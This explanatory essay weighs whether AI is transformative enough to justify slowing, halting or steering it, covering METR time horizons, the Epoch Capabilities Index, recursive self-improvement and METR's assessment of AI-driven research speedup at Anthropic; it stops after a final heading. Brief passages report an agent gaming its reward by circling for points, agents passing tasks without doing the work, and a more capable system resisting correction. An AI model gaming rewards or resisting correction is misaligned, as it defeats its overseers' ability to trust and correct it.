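# Is AI transformative enough to justify large efforts to redirect its development?

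## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence. Its best-known products can pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software, and almost a billion people use them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the infrastructure for these systems. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether to make a large effort to redirect its development. Some doubt that AI will change the world enough to warrant drastic measures. Others expect a catastrophe, and a few of those think nothing can prevent it. Still others think well-chosen laws, institutions and agreements can improve the outcome.

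During 2026 the argument spread beyond specialists. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published a 3,800-word plan for a global slowdown, and President Trump rejected such calls, as The New York Times reported in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. By November some of the most worried researchers were discussing risks only months away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), speaking for himself. He saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine added that his view is an outlier even among the people most afraid of AI, who mostly put such risks a few years away.

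### Frontier models and the worries about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Developers train the network by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through it, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and researchers still poorly understand how the network produces them.

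A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score measures how well a model did on those tasks, but it is less informative about how useful the model will be at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difference the "evaluation gap" and says that test results often overstate practical value because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives an example of failure. Developers wanted an agent to race to the finish in a game, but they rewarded it for points, and it learned to collect points by going round in circles instead. The worry is that developers could make the same mistake with a system that is much more capable than they are and has reason to stop them from correcting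 it.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI, possibly without human direction. The computer scientist I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Many who fear a catastrophe think this process would lead developers to superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, before anyone could solve alignment.

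### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added concrete descriptions, any one of which would probably qualify:

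- AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, as they stood in 2016, at about the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself.

None of these requires consciousness or superintelligence. A system that was superb at designing experiments and poor at most other things could pass.

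Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean a much larger change than most readers suppose. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that people usually took the term to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution", which typically denotes a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death or the two world wars.

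Much of the dispute arises because people use "transformative" for changes of different sizes. To address this, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three levels of change, all of which no group could in practice reverse. AI might transform a single domain, as nuclear weapons transformed war. It might affect most of life and raise productivity everywhere, as electricity did. Or it might change the measures of human progress themselves, as the industrial revolution did. Only this third level matches Karnofsky's definition. Two people may therefore expect the same future but disagree about whether AI is transformative, because one is comparing it to electricity and the other to the industrial revolution.

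Other papers define transformative AI differently. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds a condition to Karnofsky's definition, that the transition must happen much faster than the earlier ones. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term only for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. A forecast that transformative AI is decades away means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

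Nuclear weapons did not raise productivity across the economy, but they were still dangerous enough to be worth controlling. So even if an economist finds no sign of AI in the growth figures, AI could still be dangerous enough to justify redirecting its development.

### What redirecting would mean

Redirecting AI development means deliberately changing how fast AI is built, what kind is built or how it is controlled, including by halting some development. The term covers measures that have little in common.

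Slowing AI development allows more time without ruling anything out. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark heads, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced systems. Amodei's 2026 plan also concerns pace. Halting part of the work, by contrast, rules out one outcome. A ban on building superintelligence, for example, could leave today's models running in offices and hospitals. Steering research means moving money and talent towards some kinds of AI, such as models that predict the structure of proteins, and away from others, such as agents that act with little human oversight.

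Changing who controls AI does not have to slow or stop its development. In their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work suggesting that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets. They write that, if so, who controls the systems becomes the central question of political economy. People who do not fear rogue AI may still object to a handful of companies, or one government, owning the most productive technology in the economy.

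These aims can conflict. Publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download them spreads control widely, but nobody can recall the model afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards. People who want to keep a halt enforceable therefore have reason to oppose publishing weights, which campaigners against concentrated power may ask for.

### Four claims and who rejects them

A large effort to redirect AI is justified only if four claims hold together:

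- AI's effects will be large.
- The present course is bad or dangerous.
- Action can change that course.
- The gain from changing it exceeds the cost, including the benefits that people forgo.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. Rejecting any one claim removes the case for a large effort, though a small effort may still make sense. The main positions differ in which claim they reject.

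| Position | What its holders think | Claim they reject |
|---|---|---|
| Doubter | AI's effects will be too small or too gradual to justify drastic measures | The effects will be large |
| Accelerationist | The effects will be very large, and delay forgoes the benefits | The present course is bad, or the gain exceeds the cost |
| Fatalist | A catastrophe or loss of human control is coming that no feasible action would prevent | Action can change the course |
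| Reformer | Targeted laws, institutions or agreements can change the outcome | None |
| Advocate of a halt | Superintelligence would bring catastrophe, and people can and should stop anyone from building it | None |

Economic statistics have so far supported the doubters. In May 2026, Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. This fits the view of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity and the car. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, which is that each new idea takes more research effort than the last. By one estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, and AI would have to offset this decline before it could speed up growth.

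Later evidence has weakened doubts about AI's abilities more than doubts about its economic effects. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. By November 2026 OpenAI and the research group METR had both published measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Their figures differed widely, Mother Jones reported, but both found a real speedup.

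Accelerationists accept that the effects will be large. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) cites a 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that earlier automation created more jobs than it destroyed and that fears for human survival are overblown. On this view, AI's development doesn't need redirecting. Allies of his in what the broadcaster calls the tech right put more emphasis on the risk that regulation could slow innovation and let China overtake the United States. The argument about China would keep some force even if the danger to human survival were real.

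Someone can expect AI to have large effects and still reject the danger. In a debate that Shapira published as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, his guest, the commentator Prakash Narayanan, expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that AI involves many players and that somebody has to pay for every data centre, which keeps any single system from taking control of the future. Yet he gives a 5 percent chance that silicon substitutes will have replaced every human body by 2050, an outcome plenty of people would call doom. Whether the present course is bad therefore depends partly on forecasts and partly on what people would mind losing.

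Few of the people called "doomers" are fatalists. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* applies the label to Amodei, Tegmark, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. But Amodei has published a plan and Tegmark organised the pause letter, which they probably would not have done if they thought action was useless. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial risk that humanity passes a point of no return in 2027, but tells his readers not to treat such predictions as assurances. Two weeks later, in *AI #196*, he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

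The other camps also contain a mix of views. Someone can doubt that AI is exceptional and still want it redirected, since breaking up monopolies and regulating unsafe industries are normal things for governments to do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) places Daron Acemoglu, the economist whom doubters cite most readily, on both sides of its summary. He calculates modest near-term productivity gains from AI, but his work with Todd Lensman shows that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. Some of Trump's supporters want AI companies reined in because they distrust corporate power, whatever they think of superintelligence.

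People also change their positions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, had softened that view by mid-2025, and in September 2026 agreed with Amodei that development should slow. Each side also suspects the other's motives. Accelerationists accuse doomers of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and many accelerationists stand to make fortunes if nobody slows down. Neither side's motives affect whether the four claims are true.

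Reformers and advocates of a halt accept all four but disagree about the remedy. Both have to act before the evidence is complete, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who move early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Deciding whether an effort is justified therefore includes weighing the chance that it is the wrong one.

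### A self-described third way

In *Charting a Third Way for AI*, Tomicah Tillemann offers one version of the reformer's position. He is president of Project Liberty, an advocacy organisation that also builds the kind of technology he recommends. He describes a public debate between accelerationists, who see AI as wholly beneficial, and doomers, who often treat extinction as almost inevitable if AI advances further. He argues that both forget that people still shape what gets built. He considers the more immediate danger to be "extraction", in which companies collect the value of systems they trained on everyone's knowledge and data.

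His strategy has a technical part, a legal part and a coalition of more than thirty organisations to promote both. The technical part is an alternative set of open, interoperable software layers that would let people control their own data and move between AI providers. He models it on the free software that kept any single company from owning the early web. The legal part starts from Utah's Digital Choice Act of 2025, which requires social media companies to let users take their data elsewhere. South Dakota has adopted the same law, and a Virginia bill that extends the principle to AI passed the state senate 40–0.

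His proposal would redirect AI mostly by changing who controls it, with some steering towards more transparent systems. It is a coherent answer to concentrated power, but the two laws he can point to so far govern social media, and his evidence that the public wants his alternative comes from Project Liberty's own institute. The proposal does much less about misaligned superintelligence, which he agrees is reasonable to fear, because owning your data and being able to switch providers doesn't make you safer from a system that nobody controls.

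Tillemann also treats advocates of a halt as fatalists, although they predict extinction only "if the technology advances further" and make that prediction because they think the advance can be stopped. He leaves out people who doubt that AI will be revolutionary, because he takes the revolution for granted and writes that "the hype is real".

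## How fast are AI capabilities growing, and what do the tests miss?

The most direct evidence on whether AI's effects will be large is how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. The two measures people usually cite are the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both show fast growth, and most of the debate is about what that growth means for work outside the tests.

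### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools) then attempts the same task six times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent passed without doing the work.

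Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right)=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply its success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which $\log_2 t=\alpha/\beta$. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter. If $\beta$ is 0.7, for example, it is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

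A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also says that its task times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone familiar with the project would.

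### Working out a doubling time

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. These are some of them:

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 273 days later. Between the two models, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, a factor of 5.33. That is $\log_2 5.33\approx 2.42$ doublings, or one every $273/2.42\approx 113$ days. This estimate is quite uncertain. The doubling time would be 182 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and 76 days if it were at the top.

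METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a line through the logarithms of all the time horizons that set a record. The result depends a lot on the starting date. The doubling time is 196 days when the fit starts in 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so the January values are no longer exact.

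METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Locating the curve's 50 percent point requires some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. The best models of early 2026 failed very few, so one or two extra successes on long tasks could move the estimate by hours. Past the longest tasks, the curve is an extrapolation.

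METR therefore needed longer tasks, and in November 2026 it published results from a set that includes some (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to The Information's account, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The new lengths are again partly estimates. Still, the results show no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted for 2026 or 2027. The post argued that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass some check, would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and have less room to grow.

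The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive and the progress since then more impressive. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

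### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods that exam boards also use, to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. This lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests. In the version Epoch used for a related mathematics index, the chance of a right answer is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

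The ECI's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores about 150, but the 20-point gap doesn't correspond to any amount of work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points go with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's result. The same article gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for OpenAI's internal version of the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

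Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date. It used only the early data for fitting, then checked how well each curve predicted later data, mainly over the following six months.

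A single straight line fit three of the four measures poorly. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies had not been training models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

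I take it from this that progress did speed up around 2024.

However, several accelerating curves fit the data about as well as the pair of lines, so the test doesn't show whether growth will keep accelerating. The three measures that sped up also consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on other kinds of work.

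### Two hard benchmarks that fell in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with earlier scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on a different harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Comparing that score with the earlier ones would exaggerate how much the model itself had improved.

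FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent. Epoch AI later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on those 43 problems, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not exactly comparable because the problem sets differ. But even if 42 percent of the original problems had been impossible to get right, excluding them would only have raised the earlier score to about 9 percent.

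### Do the tests measure useful work?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The bar exam is the standard example of poor construct validity. GPT-4 passed it in 2023, but practicing law takes more than answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argue that such exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models have plenty of, and too little to practical skills that are harder to test.

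METR's tasks are much closer to real work than an exam is, but METR had to choose self-contained tasks that a program can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. *How to game the METR plot* adds that AI companies train their models on these kinds of task, so the trend may not carry over to others. METR partly addressed this in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found similar exponential trends in other work, including self-driving and general computer use. The data were weaker, however, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

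The results from November 2026 are the doubters' best evidence so far. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mowshowitz, who is not one of the doubters, made a similar complaint about one of those two in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, saying that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

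These are small tests at two research organisations, and both set a high standard. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) gave "relatively low-skill, computer-based work like remote executive assistance" as an example of what models could not do reliably. Twenty months later, the failures that made news were in designing evaluations for METR's own researchers. That doesn't prove models can now do the easier work reliably, but it suggests that the objection applies to harder work than it used to.

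### Half the time is not reliable

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is far from reliable. If the formula for the curve held at every success rate, with $\beta$ at 0.7, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. If that's right, AI systems will become reliable at long tasks, but later than the headline figures suggest.

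Naam doubts that AI capabilities are growing that fast in real work. He estimates from internal company data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates from the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference comes from METR's timing, because an expert in the task's field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. That still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam also finds that the length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

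OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more favourable results on longer tasks. Agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the horizon at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's finding if agents have improved faster at long tasks than at avoiding occasional failures on short ones. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so it is hard to trust either trend completely. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

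How much an AI agent's unreliability matters depends on who is harmed when it fails. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard a bad attempt and run the agent again, but a hospital often can't. An attacker trying to break into a computer network may need only one success in a hundred attempts. Low reliability could therefore hold back AI's economic benefits for years and do much less to limit its misuse.

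### Do language models lack something essential?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that models trained mainly on text don't learn how the physical world behaves, and that they can't plan properly because they produce an answer one piece at a time. He has also argued that their errors compound. If each step has a chance $e$ of going irretrievably wrong, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a chain of a thousand steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

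The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again can fix many of its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The compounding argument is therefore a poor guide to work where mistakes are visible, though it is more useful when nobody notices them until much later.

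Some of the sceptics' more specific predictions have failed. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were answering that correctly within about a year. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out the same year, and every measure described above has risen steeply since. In July 2025, Brookings dismissed AI research by agents, a position that also looks hard to defend now that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

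Marcus's complaint about reliability still stands, and so does the doubt about judgment. LeCun's main claim is also unresolved. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). No benchmark score can refute that while models still fail at things people find easy. But AI could be transformative even if he is right, because Karnofsky's definition doesn't require human-level ability at everything.

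## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next models. If this makes research much faster, and the resulting models speed it up even more, capabilities that would otherwise take a decade to develop could arrive within a year or two. If the models help only modestly, or each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress will keep depending mainly on money, chips and people.

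Much of the dispute depends on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Doubters who expect AI to spread gradually assume that society will have time to adapt between one generation of models and the next. Many people who want a halt expect recursive self-improvement to take that time away. Reformers need laws and safety methods to keep up with the systems they apply to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that very rapid progress could turn a small technical lead into a huge one, giving one company or government abilities that nobody else has.

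They also explain why economic statistics might not show such a change. AI could get much better at the narrow skills that AI research uses, such as optimising code, without getting much better at most other paid work. AI research would then speed up while economic growth stayed the same, at least at first.

### The condition for runaway growth

I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because even if machines did all the research, the difficulty of making discoveries could rise faster than the machines improved. They call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips.

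Their condition uses algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. In simplified notation, the acceleration is self-sustaining if

$$r\times k\times u>1$$

- $r$ is the return to research. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it is lower when ideas are harder to find.
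- $k$ is the number of ECI points that a model gains when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.
- $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from using a model that scores one ECI point higher.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes $r$ about 1. This means research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. They take $k$ to be about 6.5 from Epoch AI's data, so a doubling of efficiency adds $6.5\times\ln 2\approx 4.5$ ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself if $u$ is above $1/6.5\approx 0.15$, meaning that each point increases research effort by more than roughly 15 percent.

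Suppose each point adds only 9 percent. Doubling efficiency then multiplies research effort by $1.09^{4.5}\approx 1.47$, but effort would have to double to keep the next doubling from taking longer. If the rate of improvement is proportional to research effort, the next doubling takes about 36 percent longer than this one, and the one after that takes longer still. Progress continues but slows, unless the company adds people or chips.

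Suppose instead that each point adds 20 percent. A doubling of efficiency then multiplies research effort by $1.2^{4.5}\approx 2.27$, so the next doubling takes about 12 percent less time. If the numbers never changed, the doubling times would keep shrinking, and efficiency would become infinite after about eight times the length of the first one. That can't happen, so $r$, $k$ or $u$ would have to fall at some point, but a great deal could change before then.

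### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity has risen 9 percent per ECI point for recent models, which is below the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be lower. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

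The same method gives these results for different gains in productivity:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop ($r\times k\times u$) | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 11.7 times | 1.00 | At the threshold |

Naam, in a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation above, that corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times, which overlaps with what METR's survey found. Naam agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is below the threshold. How far below depends largely on how much AI really helps researchers, which self-reports measure poorly.

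The return to research is uncertain too. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1, and a 9 percent gain per point would be enough to cross the threshold. However, a tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with the ECI. It would add 15 points a year, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add another 9 to 10, for a total of 24 to 25. Epoch AI has measured a total of about 14 points a year. With a threefold efficiency gain, the total would be 16 to 18 points, which is much closer.

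Both $u$ and $r$ have probably changed recently. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so $u$ is probably rising, and an average over 16 points understates what the latest models add. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing by much more than threefold, which would make $r$ smaller. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but might become so soon.

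A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At a strength of 0.56, each gain from outside leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to another in the same proportion, and so on. The total is $1+0.56+0.56^2+\dots=1/(1-0.56)\approx 2.3$ times the original gain. A company's progress could therefore double in speed without runaway growth.

### What METR found at Anthropic

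Progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff were there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, figures for spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

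METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and its figure across all developers was 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

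The index may exaggerate the speedup. It mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Slow progress in that period would help explain why the figure for Anthropic is higher than the figure for all developers. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the speedup, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

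METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution is 0.8 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old pace, AI's contribution is 0.24 times the old pace, and if it has tripled, 1.6 times. METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

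Some of the evidence comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos, a model from the spring, without a lasting change in pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. They also show how far behind outsiders can be when they judge the pace of progress from released products.

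Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

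Even if the polls were right, a 12-fold gain for individuals could mean a much smaller gain for the company. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments, stays the same, the project takes $0.5+0.5/12\approx 0.54$ of its former time, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 people without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In answer to a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power. These are still opinions, but this is a better way to ask, because people tend to be more careful about what a tool is worth when they have to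 imagine losing colleagues for it.

### Redactions and Anthropic's own figures

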